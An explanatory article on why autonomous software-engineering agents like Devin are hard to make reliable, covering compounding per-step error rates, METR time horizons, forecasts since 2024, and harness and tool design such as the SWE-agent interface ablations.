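# Why autonomous AI software-engineering agents are hard to build: from a convincing interface to reliable work

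## What an autonomous software-engineering agent is

An autonomous software-engineering agent is a program that takes a request such as "fix this bug", finds the relevant code, edits it, runs and tests it, and hands over a finished change for a person to approve. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, makes the decisions. The startup Cognition made the idea famous in March 2024, when its chief executive, Scott Wu, announced Devin and billed it as the first AI software engineer.

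### From completing text to taking actions

A language model takes a stretch of text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token is based on all the text so far and is then added to that text. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, including a good deal of program code, so a model given half a function usually produces a plausible second half, and a model given a question usually produces an answer. The model only outputs text. It doesn't open files or run programs on its own, and coding products differ mostly in who does these and the other tasks that the model can't do alone.

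In code completion, which came first, the model proposes the next line or block as the programmer types in an editor. GitHub Copilot began this way, and programmers could accept or ignore each suggestion (Shao, 2026, *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*). A bad suggestion wastes a second or two, and the programmer still decides what to build, which file to open and when to run the result.

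A programmer using a chat assistant describes a problem, gets back a block of code, copies it into the right file, runs it, and pastes any error message back into the chat. The model's only information about the real program is what the user has pasted in. This process is tedious, but it also means a human sees every failure first.

With an agent, a person no longer has to relay commands and results between the model and the computer. Some of the model's output consists of commands, such as opening a file or running tests, and the surrounding software carries them out and adds the results to the model's input. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model working in a loop with outside tools, acting and receiving the results until the task counts as complete. In practice, the agent usually decides when that is. An agent's output can also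 be large. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) contrasts code completion with agents that turn a task description into an entire proposed change.

In the June conference talk *The Making of Devin*, Wu (2024) grouped ChatGPT, Copilot and the code editor Cursor into a first wave of "text completion products". The user supplies the beginning, and the model supplies the rest. Agents add decision-making, he said, and with it "a lot higher bar of consistency". The distinction still holds, but his examples are dated. Milanese and colleagues count both Copilot and Cursor among the five coding agents whose work they track, along with Devin, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so the same brand can cover all three ways of working.

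### The parts of a software project, and of an agent

A repository holds a software project's files and the history of every change to them. Someone who finds a bug or wants a feature files a short report called an issue. A programmer with a change ready opens a pull request, a proposal that shows the old and new lines so that colleagues can comment, ask for revisions, and either merge the change into the shared code or decline it. GitHub is the best-known site for hosting repositories, issues and pull requests.

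A test is a small program that runs part of the code and checks the result. A test of an addition function might give it 2 and 3 and fail unless it returns 5. Projects accumulate hundreds or thousands of tests, and developers run them all after a change to check that what used to work still does. Writing tests is a normal part of the job. Milanese and colleagues examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects and found that about 60% changed test code, whether or not an agent had taken part. But a test suite catches only what somebody thought to check, which matters a great deal when an agent uses the suite to judge its own work.

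An agent's harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages the model's input. The sandbox is an isolated computer where the agent runs commands and edits files, so that a bad command damages a disposable copy rather than someone's laptop. The context window is the limited amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model can process at once. Wu's example of a production system in his June talk had thousands of files and hundreds of thousands of lines, so an agent working on a system that size has to choose which parts to read.

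None of this machinery is trivial to build. In Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer*, an undated interview on a customer page, Wu said that whenever Cognition changes which model does which task, it has to retune the prompts, tool definitions, context handling and the monitoring that detects when an agent goes off track. He said roughly 50 to 70 engineers work on this. Cognition had also rebuilt its sandboxing many times, because a machine that starts quickly is no use until it has the latest code and its dependencies. Both companies have a commercial interest in this account, but the headcount gives some idea of how much engineering users don't see.

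### What Cognition announced

*Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), the launch post published on 12 March, describes an agent with three standard programming tools: a shell (a text window for typing commands), a code editor and a web browser, all inside a sandbox. Devin was meant to report its progress in real time, take feedback and work through design choices with the user.

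In the same post, Wu made the much larger claim that advances in "long-term reasoning and planning" let Devin plan and carry out "complex engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions". Wu also wrote that Devin could recall relevant context at every step, learn over time and fix its mistakes.

Demonstrations accompanied the text. In one, Devin worked on a real bug in the logarithm calculations of sympy, a Python algebra library. It set up the code, reproduced the bug, then wrote and tested a fix. In another, it built a website simulating the Game of Life, added features as the user asked for them, and put the site online. It also set up training for a language model, given only a link to a research repository, and did a job from the freelance marketplace Upwork, though outsiders later disputed the Upwork demonstration. Wu reported a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses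 real GitHub issues.

Viewers of Cognition's demonstrations could see that Devin had a shell, an editor and a browser, but they couldn't tell whether it could make thousands of sound decisions in a row. Cognition had chosen the demonstrations itself and had not yet published its detailed technical report, and people who wanted to try Devin on their own code had to join a waitlist.

Wu made much the same distinction in his June talk, where he described building Devin as both "a very deep core capabilities question" and "a pretty interesting product design problem". The interface is everything a person uses to give an agent a task, watch it work and receive the result, including the chat box, the visible terminal, the progress messages and the page showing the proposed change. Backend capability is what the model and its harness must together get right between the request and the result. The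 shell involves both, since the window on the user's screen is part of the interface, while choosing the next command and interpreting its output are part of backend capability.

Cognition's own architecture is divided in a roughly similar way. In *Cognition*, an investor's profile of the company, Yuan and Chen describe a version for large customers in which the shell, editor and browser are in a "Dev Box" on the customer's cloud, while a separate "Brain" stays on Cognition's side.

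### One bug, from report to merged change

In an invented example, a small web application lets sports clubs publish their fixtures. A club secretary files an issue: "Events show up a day early in the month calendar. Week view is fine." A developer on the project posts a link to the issue in the team's chat and asks the agent to fix it.

For this step, the interface provides a place to type and a quick reply. Devin has worked this way since at least mid-2024, when Wu showed a colleague asking for a colour change in the chat program Slack, after which Devin opened a pull request for a human to merge. The system behind the chat box has to work out what the secretary meant, and the secretary's report is slightly wrong. Only events without a start time, such as an all-day tournament, appear a day early, while evening matches appear correctly. The secretary also didn't think to mention living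 in Chicago. Users "systematically under-specify tasks", Wu said in the Anthropic interview, and an agent that misreads the task at the start carries that mistake through the rest of its work.

Once the sandbox starts, the agent lists the files in a terminal, searches for the calendar code and opens a few files. It then tries to reproduce the problem, as a careful engineer would. It creates an all-day event for 14 June, opens the month calendar in its browser and sees the event on the correct date, so it finds no bug.

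The application stores an all-day event as midnight at the start of that day in UTC, the world's reference time, and the month calendar converts this to the viewer's local time. Chicago in June is five hours behind UTC, so midnight on the 14th becomes seven in the evening on the 13th, and the calendar shows the event on the wrong day. The sandbox's clock is set to UTC, as is common on cloud machines, so the conversion changes nothing there. An agent could reasonably close the issue as impossible to reproduce. To find the cause, it has to suspect time zones, realise that its machine's time zone setting hides the fault, change the setting and look again.

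Wu's talk describes this kind of search well, as adding print statements, checking the logs, moving between files, and running real code after each decision to find out what happened. A visible terminal lets the user follow all these steps, but it would show a pointless search just as clearly.

Next the agent has to choose a fix. Adding a day in the month calendar is quick and corrects the date for Chicago, but the calendar in Berlin, which used to be correct, would then show 15 June. A better fix is to leave all-day dates unconverted. But evening matches use the same conversion function and do need converting, so the change has to separate the two kinds of event.

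A project's maintainer may reject even a correct fix. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition that assesses whether a maintainer would merge a change. It grades test quality, scope, style and fit with the project's standards as well as correctness. An agent that rewrote all of the application's date handling to fix one calendar might well fail on scope. Any of these fixes would look equally tidy in the editor pane.

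The agent must then decide whether it has finished. It runs the test suite and everything passes, but everything also passed before the change, because the tests run on UTC too. The result shows that the agent hasn't broken anything the suite covers, but not whether it has fixed the bug. To check the fix, the agent needs a new test with the clock set to Chicago that fails on the old code and passes on the new, and preferably a second test for Berlin. It should probably also check whether the reminder emails use the same conversion, even though nobody asked it to. The interface can show green ticks and a cheerful message whether or not the agent has done any of this.

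Agents do stop too early. In the same talk, Wu demonstrated a game in which the player sees two faces and one name and picks the face that matches. Devin put a first version online with the names still printed on both photographs, which gave away the answer. Wu acknowledged that he might not have specified this exactly, and he fixed it with one sentence of feedback. He could do that because the mistake was easy to see, whereas nobody in Berlin would ever see the calendar bug.

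Finally, the agent opens a pull request and a developer reads it. The interface for this step has become richer since 2024. Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* says that Devin now records itself clicking through what it has built. But a recording of the calendar made on a UTC machine would show the tournament in the correct square even if the agent had fixed nothing. The reviewer needs a true account of the cause, what the agent tested and what it left alone, and producing one again requires backend capability. In the Anthropic interview, Wu measures success by whether the pull request gets merged. That is sensible for a business, but it depends partly on how carefully the reviewer checked the work.

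### The category in late 2026

Agents of this kind are now common. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 90% used one at work at least weekly. According to GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the share of pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September. Devin is one of many such agents, and a fairly small one on public GitHub. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* counted about 1,350 Devin pull requests there per weekday between May and October, compared with an estimated 90,500 for Claude Code. That count excludes private repositories, where a company like Citigroup, whose 14,000 Devin users Shao mentions, would presumably do most of its work.

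## The argument that a good interface is not enough

Cognition's launch of Devin set off an argument among developers over whether it could do anything new or only looked as if it could. Siebe (2024), in *Breakthrough in AI agents?*, shared a blog post about Devin on a discussion forum. James Sullivan, a software engineer, commented there on 20 March that the product was "a repackaging of current capabilities into a new UI" (user interface). He estimated that writing code is only a fifth of software development, and that the simple kind in Cognition's demonstrations is maybe a twentieth. He suspected that weaknesses in reasoning, counting and precision would hold generative AI back for a while.

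A developer in an OpenAI forum thread, *Fully Autonomous AI Software Engineer Devin*, made much the same complaint, saying that Devin fed one agent's output into the next, gave the agents some tools, and displayed the process "so it'll look cool for the masses". Both critics were guessing, since Cognition was keeping quiet about how Devin worked. They probably also understated the engineering between the model and the interface, which Wu later described to Anthropic.

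Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and wrote the blog post Siebe had shared, was far more impressed. He thought Devin was a clear advance on earlier agents at many-step tasks and at correcting itself. But he thought there was a long way to go from finishing small tasks to writing code that people can maintain, build on and safely deploy. He called that goal "AGI complete", meaning about as hard as building an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He agreed with Bindu Reddy, an AI executive, that automating software engineering was at least three to five years away, though he added that this isn't very many years.

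Part of Mowshowitz's worry was about incentives, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily remove it. A senior engineer warns a manager when a request will cause trouble later, while an agent just does what the manager asked, and somebody has to maintain the resulting code. Mowshowitz also mistook Devin's 13.86% on SWE-bench for the share of freelance jobs it completed. A reader corrected him, but his argument doesn't depend on that figure.

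### The march of nines

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, whether long tasks depended on longer context windows. Douglas thought agents were held back more by a lack of "nines of reliability" than by context length. In this engineers' shorthand, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. A model that can't complete one task after another with high enough probability never looks like an agent, however well it does each task alone. He therefore expected agents to arrive rather suddenly. He said models of GPT-4's generation weren't good enough, but the next increase in scale might add the nine they needed.

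Patel objected that this was just another description of why long tasks are hard. Douglas agreed, and said the problem was that agents succeed at each task 90% of the time, when 99% would be enough. An agent that has to complete ten tasks in a row would succeed about 35% of the time at the first rate and about 90% at the second.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, expected software engineering to be automated in the same way as driving. Ryan Peterman summarised Karpathy's post about this in *How AI Will Affect Your Career*, a newsletter from launch week. In cars, people first drove while the system collected data. Software then took over narrow tasks such as staying in lane, and later turns and lane changes. When the system eventually had every feature, engineers still had years of work left on rare situations. Peterman added that humans would oversee the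 process for a long time.

Karpathy made the argument more fully on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. Around 2014 he had taken a flawless ride through Palo Alto in a Waymo car and thought the technology was close. More than a decade later he still considered it unfinished. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine of reliability, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work. His team at Tesla added two or three nines in five years. He thought production software was similar, because one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people. He made an exception for "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program to an AI and hardly looks at the code.

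This is one man's experience of one industry, and the parallel is loose. A car makes its mistakes on the road, while an agent makes most of its mistakes in a sandbox, and tests and a reviewer can catch them before they reach the public. An agent can therefore be useful at a success rate that would be lethal in traffic. How useful it is depends on whether its failures are visible. If a tool fails one time in ten and stops with an error message, a person only has to deal with that one failure. If the bad result looks just like the nine good ones, the person has to check all ten, which takes away much of the saving.

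### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and a single failure ruins the whole task. The chance of completing the task is then p^n.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | effectively zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

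Wu had advertised tasks with "thousands of decisions". Under these assumptions, an agent that gets 99.9% of its decisions right finishes a thousand-decision task a little over a third of the time. To finish half the time, it could make no more than about one error in every 1,440 decisions.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round. If p^H = s, where s is the success rate someone wants, then taking logarithms gives the number of steps H that an agent can manage:

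H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of completing the whole job (s = 50%), an agent with 98% accuracy per step can manage 34 steps. At 99% it can manage 69, and at 99.9% it can manage 693. Going from 98% to 99% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of job the agent can do. The formula p^n is a reason for pessimism about any given model, which is how people usually use it, but it is also a reason for optimism about future models, because small gains in accuracy near 100% make much longer jobs possible. Douglas's expectation of a sudden arrival follows from the same formula.

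The assumption that one failure ruins everything is plainly too harsh. Say the agent errs on a fraction e of its steps and catches and repairs a fraction r of those errors before they do damage. Only e(1 − r) of its steps now fail for good, so the chance of finishing becomes:

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

With a 2% error rate per step and no repair, an agent completes 100 steps 13% of the time. Catching and fixing half of its errors raises that to 37%, the same as making half as many. Catching and fixing nine in ten cuts the lasting error rate to 0.2% and raises the completion rate to 82%. So an agent can become reliable without making far fewer errors, provided it can tell when something has gone wrong. That can be hard. A crash is easy to notice, but in the invented calendar bug, the agent's own machine displayed the right date all along.

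### From steps to hours

Steps are hard to count. The calendar fix might take 30 or 300, depending on whether a step is a decision, a command or a token. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, avoided this problem in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) by measuring a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. He used results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software and research tasks of known length.

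Suppose that for each minute of such work the agent has the same small chance of failing, given that it has got that far. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate, written λ. A constant hazard rate means that the probability of getting through a task of length t falls exponentially:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

The longest task an agent completes with probability q is its time horizon at q. Setting S(t) equal to q and solving gives T(q) = −ln(q)/λ. Agents differ in λ, but λ cancels when one horizon is divided by another:

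T(80%) / T(50%) = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

So an agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour should complete 80% of those that take about 19 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in its data, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25 rather than the predicted 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. By the same rule, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth.

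The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive element, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This explains how an agent can have a one-day horizon even though two days' work is just one day's work followed by another. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has a 25% chance of getting both days right.

METR had found that horizons were doubling every seven months. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten, which takes a little over three doublings to recover, so Ord's model predicts about two years per nine. This gives a time estimate for each step in Karpathy's march of nines. His two or three nines in five years at Tesla is a similar pace, though surely by coincidence.

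Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted the same data with a Weibull distribution. This has one more parameter, k:

S(t) = e^(−(λt)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, with little change as models improved. The ratio of horizons becomes (ln(q)/ln(0.5))^(1/k). For the agent with the one-hour half-life, a k of 0.6 raises the chance of success on a four-hour task from 6% to 20%, but it shortens the 80% horizon from 19 minutes to 9 and the 99% horizon from 52 seconds to about 3. Each extra nine of reliability now shortens the horizon by a factor of 46, which would take a bit over three years to make up at the old doubling rate.

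The three-second estimate is too small to take literally, because METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and puts the 99% horizon about 20 times further out. Ord concluded that nobody really knows where the 99% horizons are, and that a lot of useful work needs 99% reliability. This slightly weakens the optimists' case, since the 50% horizon that forecasters usually quote is very weak evidence that an agent can work dependably.

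Human success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's data, human professionals succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would give 6%. Hamilton's estimate of k for humans is 0.37, which gives 22%. Ord suggested in 2025 that people might be better at going back and fixing their mistakes, or that the human curve might average over people of different ability. Differences between tasks could similarly distort the curve for agents. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, agents tend to fail the hard ones early and the remaining tasks are mostly easy, so the hazard appears to fall even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

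### Where the simple model goes wrong

Sinha and colleagues tested the independence assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, the openly available Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been constant, that would mean about 95% per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

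To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Even with an error-free history, the models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell, and larger models were no less prone to this. A language model continues the text it has, and mistakes in that text apparently make further mistakes more likely. For these models, p^n therefore overestimates the chance of getting n steps right when p is the accuracy of the first step.

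The effect disappeared in "thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. These models also completed many more steps. Asked to do several additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, the thinking version, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Coding agents now mostly run on models of this kind, so this source of decay has probably shrunk considerably since 2024. But keeping a running total is very different from maintaining a codebase, and the dictionary task doesn't require the model to notice that the plan itself is wrong.

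Other errors hardly matter. Arbuzov and Dong (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argued this about tokens. They cited measurements suggesting that only 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, while the rest become more predictable as the text grows. They replaced the single error rate with two:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here k is the number of key tokens (not Hamilton's k), and e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on the others. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 1% error rate, the chance of a text with no errors is about 0.004%. If only 50 of them carry that risk and the rest are always right, the chance is about 60%. The argument is partly theoretical and concerns tokens, but it carries over naturally to an agent's actions. An agent that opens the wrong file loses a few seconds, but if it wrongly decides that the calendar has no bug, it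 ends the job without fixing it.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026), a follow-up, adds that errors repeat. It cites a study of 14 models on HumanEval, a set of small programming exercises, in which two kinds of error made up 86% of failures. This figure is less helpful than it sounds because one of the two, Python's AssertionError, covers many different mistakes. A program reports it when a test finds that a condition doesn't hold, which mostly means that the code ran and gave the wrong answer. More usefully, the paper re-examined the best-known evidence for steep decay and found that the decline in success depended mainly on the structure of the task, such as how many facts the model had to combine, and much less on the length of the text.

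Some failures also have nothing to do with luck. Douglas, who had by then moved to Anthropic, came round to this view in a May 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* He said that nines of reliability were "probably not what's limiting" agents. In his view, agents handled difficult but self-contained problems well, and struggled with missing context, changes across many files, and vague jobs that needed a lot of exploring. They struggled most without a good feedback loop, such as a test that passes or fails. Trenton Bricken, his colleague and fellow guest, still thought that agents were limited by the nines.

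If Douglas is right, p^n misdescribes many failures by treating them as random. An agent that hasn't seen the relevant file will probably make the same wrong choice on every attempt.

### Whether money can buy reliability

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed this question and came close to agreeing on a test. Cotra asked whether Narayanan would change his mind if an agent could shop or plan a wedding dependably, but was slow and far too expensive because it triple-checked everything. Narayanan said that would be "super convincing", since he expected the cost to fall soon enough. But he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power, without new ideas, would produce such an agent.

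Narayanan thought that agents would often have to learn to handle odd cases by doing real work inside real organisations, and that this would take time however good the model was. People are also slow to let a system practise on them when mistakes have serious consequences, which is why he found tools that write research reports more useful than tools that buy things. Cotra thought training on games, code and simulations might carry over to messier work. Narayanan granted that strong carry-over would be evidence against his view.

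The thinking models are partial evidence for Cotra's side. They use more computation on each answer, and in Sinha's experiment this made them much more reliable. But developers first had to find a way to train models to use the extra computation well, which Narayanan could fairly call a new idea. Sinha and colleagues also tried a cruder way of using more computation, running a model several times in parallel and combining the answers, but this didn't reproduce the gains from using a larger model.

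An obvious way to spend money on a software task is to try it again. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts. But the attempts may not be independent. For example, seven agents looking at the calendar on machines set to UTC would all report that there is no bug. Something also has to identify the successful attempt, and a test suite can do this only if it covers the problem.

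Retrying also gets more expensive as tasks get longer. *Agent Economics*, a rough calculation posted on a forum, points out that under Ord's original model the cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while the cost of human labour grows in proportion to it. An agent with a one-hour half-life succeeds at a four-hour task about once in 16 attempts. If every attempt ran to the end, each success would take about 64 hours' worth of work.

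If the same task is split into four one-hour pieces, and each piece is checked before the next begins, each takes two attempts on average, so the whole job takes eight hours of work instead of 64. Without the checks, all four pieces would still come out right only 6% of the time, because in Ord's model splitting a task doesn't by itself change the chance of completing it correctly.

Some people think that dividing projects into smaller tasks will make time horizons irrelevant. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog argued that once agents can handle tasks of a certain length, a coordinating agent should be able to split a project of any size into pieces that long. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that eight hours would be enough for most work.

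Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considers more carefully whether large projects can be split into smaller tasks. People can't usefully divide the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on all the earlier ones. A browser game that takes a day to build is a little easier to divide, but its parts keep affecting one another. A month's work splits quite well, and writing down how the pieces fit together may even help a team do better. Projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller ones. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore keep a project of any size moving, with some agents managing and others doing the work.

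Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work. Teams rely on a shared understanding of the whole project that the written tasks never fully capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and very patient, so they can keep far more thorough records than any human team would tolerate. She expected the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of projects. Agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take one person weeks or months. Both jobs came with unusually exact specifications, which make each piece easy to check, so these successes roughly fit the arithmetic.

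### How the forecasts fared

The boldest optimists of March 2024 were wrong about how soon agents would improve. One participant in the OpenAI thread said that his customised version of ChatGPT already outdid Devin, and offered as proof a shooting game it had built in under 20 minutes. Writing a small game from scratch is among the easiest tests for such a system. Another participant had tried hard to get GPT-4 to build larger things, and concluded that it couldn't keep track of a large idea. A reader of Mowshowitz's post guessed that Devin would turn out to be GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with many prompts. He bet that some agent would exceed 80% on SWE-bench within six months, and paid when none did.

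Clever prompting around the models of 2024 wasn't enough, but the sceptics' claims in the same thread have held up no better. One sceptic said that language models couldn't yet help even with looking things up in documentation, and predicted that developers would be replaced in 10 to 12 years. The claim about documentation was out of date within about a year, though the prediction still has a decade to run.

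In the May 2025 episode, Douglas predicted that agents able to do close to a day's work for a junior engineer would exist sometime between the end of that year and the following May. Cotra reported METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, meaning it could complete tasks that take a human about 12 hours roughly half the time. Douglas was right if succeeding half the time counts as doing the work.

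On 14 January 2026, Cotra herself forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. On 5 March she wrote that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative", and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She warned that the 12-hour estimate was very noisy and that METR might struggle to find tasks long enough to measure later models. Her post also noted that METR's collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

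Karpathy predicted that the "year of agents" would more likely be a decade, as Willison (2025) reports in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Willison notes that by an agent Karpathy meant something like an employee or an intern, which is a higher bar than a program that runs commands in a loop. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that ten years is still not much time, and that a gradual transition leads to the same outcome.

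By June 2026 Karpathy sounded much more excited. Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that people could ask Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, for anything, including dashboards, single-use apps, a test suite ten times the size and giant research projects. Mistakes do little harm in much of that work, so it fits his earlier exemption for vibe coding. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of one of his talks, he admits that the code itself sometimes gives him "a little bit of a heart attack" because, although it works, it is bloated and full of copied passages and brittle abstractions. The *Playbook* suggests that nothing fundamental prevents AI companies from training models to have better taste, and that they just haven't done it yet.

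That is very close to Mowshowitz's worry in 2024, when he distinguished code that works from code that people can maintain. His "at least" three years end in March 2027. Agents now draft a large share of the world's code changes, but nobody has yet automated the whole job.

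## The loop, the tools and the limited memory

At the centre of every coding agent is a short loop. In outline it looks like this:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, task]

while budget remains:
    prompt = fit(history, context window)
    action = model(prompt)
    if action is "finished":
        return the changed code
    output = run(action, sandbox)
    history = history + [action, output]

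return whatever has changed so far
```

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of the loop step by step. Codex starts the history with general instructions, a list of tools, the rules on file and network access, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and the request itself. The loop then repeats until the model produces a message without a tool request. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

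In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, about four million lines, and found a version of this loop in every one. The core of the smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python, while Codex has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Most of the extra code in the big systems handles safety, extensions and the user's experience, and in OpenCode about three-fifths of it is the terminal, web and desktop interfaces. Barbaste and colleagues found no evidence that more sophisticated loops score better on benchmarks, although the scores available to them were self-reported and came from different models.

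So anyone can copy the loop. The hard part is coping when one of its lines goes wrong.

### What goes wrong at each line

The budget stops a stuck agent from repeating a failing command forever. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose parts they could swap one at a time. It tells the model to change its approach after five identical calls in a row, ends the run after eight identical failures, and allows at most 300 steps. Raising the budget may not help much. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave their agent $4 per task. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps and unsuccessful ones an average of 21, and 93% of the successes came before the money ran out.

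The next line has to fit the history into the context window. If it leaves the history unchanged, the run fails once the history outgrows the window, but removing text may discard something the agent needs 50 steps later.

The model's output may not be a usable action. If a command is malformed, SWE-agent returns an error message and prompts the model to try again. Models also sometimes call tools that don't exist. When Fan and colleagues removed every file and search tool and left only the shell, the smallest of their four models, Nemotron-3 30B, kept calling tools it had learned in training. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 66% of its runs ended that way.

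The model's output also determines when the loop ends. In Codex, a response that doesn't request a tool ends the turn, so if the model writes "Now I'll run the tests" without requesting a tool, the tests don't run. A few harnesses add a check before the loop ends. According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenHands can have a second model evaluate a finished run and send the agent back to work, and Hermes has a guard that can keep the loop going.

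The line that runs the action has the most ways to fail. A command can hang, so harnesses set time limits, but a working test suite can take ten minutes. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), mini-SWE-agent killed every command after 30 seconds, so agents had to start long jobs in the background and wait for them. A command can also print too much. Fan's harness cuts each result to 24,000 characters, which could easily drop the line that matters. Claude Code runs several file reads at once, but it doesn't run edits or shell commands in parallel because two of them might change the same thing.

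Many Linux commands print nothing when they succeed, and an empty result gives the model little information, so SWE-agent inserts a sentence saying that the command ran successfully and produced no output.

### Commands designed for a model

Programmers' tools are designed for people, who can skim. A person who searches a large project and gets 300 matches can easily scroll past most of them. A language model has to process every match, which costs money, uses up the context window and can distract it from the few that matter. People also see visual cues, such as a red underline beneath a typing mistake, that a model working only with text doesn't receive.

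Yang and colleagues concluded that models needed their own interface after testing GPT-4 Turbo with an ordinary Linux shell. The model went from folder to folder, listing the contents of each. To change a few lines in the middle of a file, it had to rewrite the whole file or use `sed`, a search-and-replace command that is awkward for edits of several lines. Neither method shows the result, so a bad edit could go unnoticed for many steps.

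SWE-agent, released in 2024, added a handful of simple commands on top of the shell:

- Three search commands look for file names, for text in one file, or for text in a whole folder. They return at most 50 results. If there are more, the agent gets none of them and a suggestion to search more narrowly.
- A viewer shows 100 numbered lines of a file at a time, along with how many lines lie above and below. The agent can scroll or jump to a line.
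- An edit command replaces a range of lines and immediately displays the new version.
- A linter, a program that finds errors in code without running it, checks every edit. If the edit would introduce a serious error such as a missing bracket, SWE-agent discards it, shows the agent the problem and asks for another attempt.

The researchers then removed or altered these features one by one and tested each version on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes.

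| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No example of a solved task in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Every past output kept in full, instead of the last five | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| Linux shell only | 11.0% |
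| No edit command | 10.3% |

The small differences could be luck, since 1.7 points is only five tasks, but the large ones are less likely to be. Without the edit command, the agent did no better than with a plain shell, even with all the other improvements. A search command that showed one result at a time, as many text editors do, was worse than none, because the model tended to keep requesting the next result until it had gone through every match.

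The syntax check limits a particularly harmful kind of failure, the failed edit. More than half of SWE-agent's runs on the full benchmark included at least one. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance was only 57.2%. Similarly, errors in Sinha's running totals led to further errors, and an automatic check is an easy way to stop the first one.

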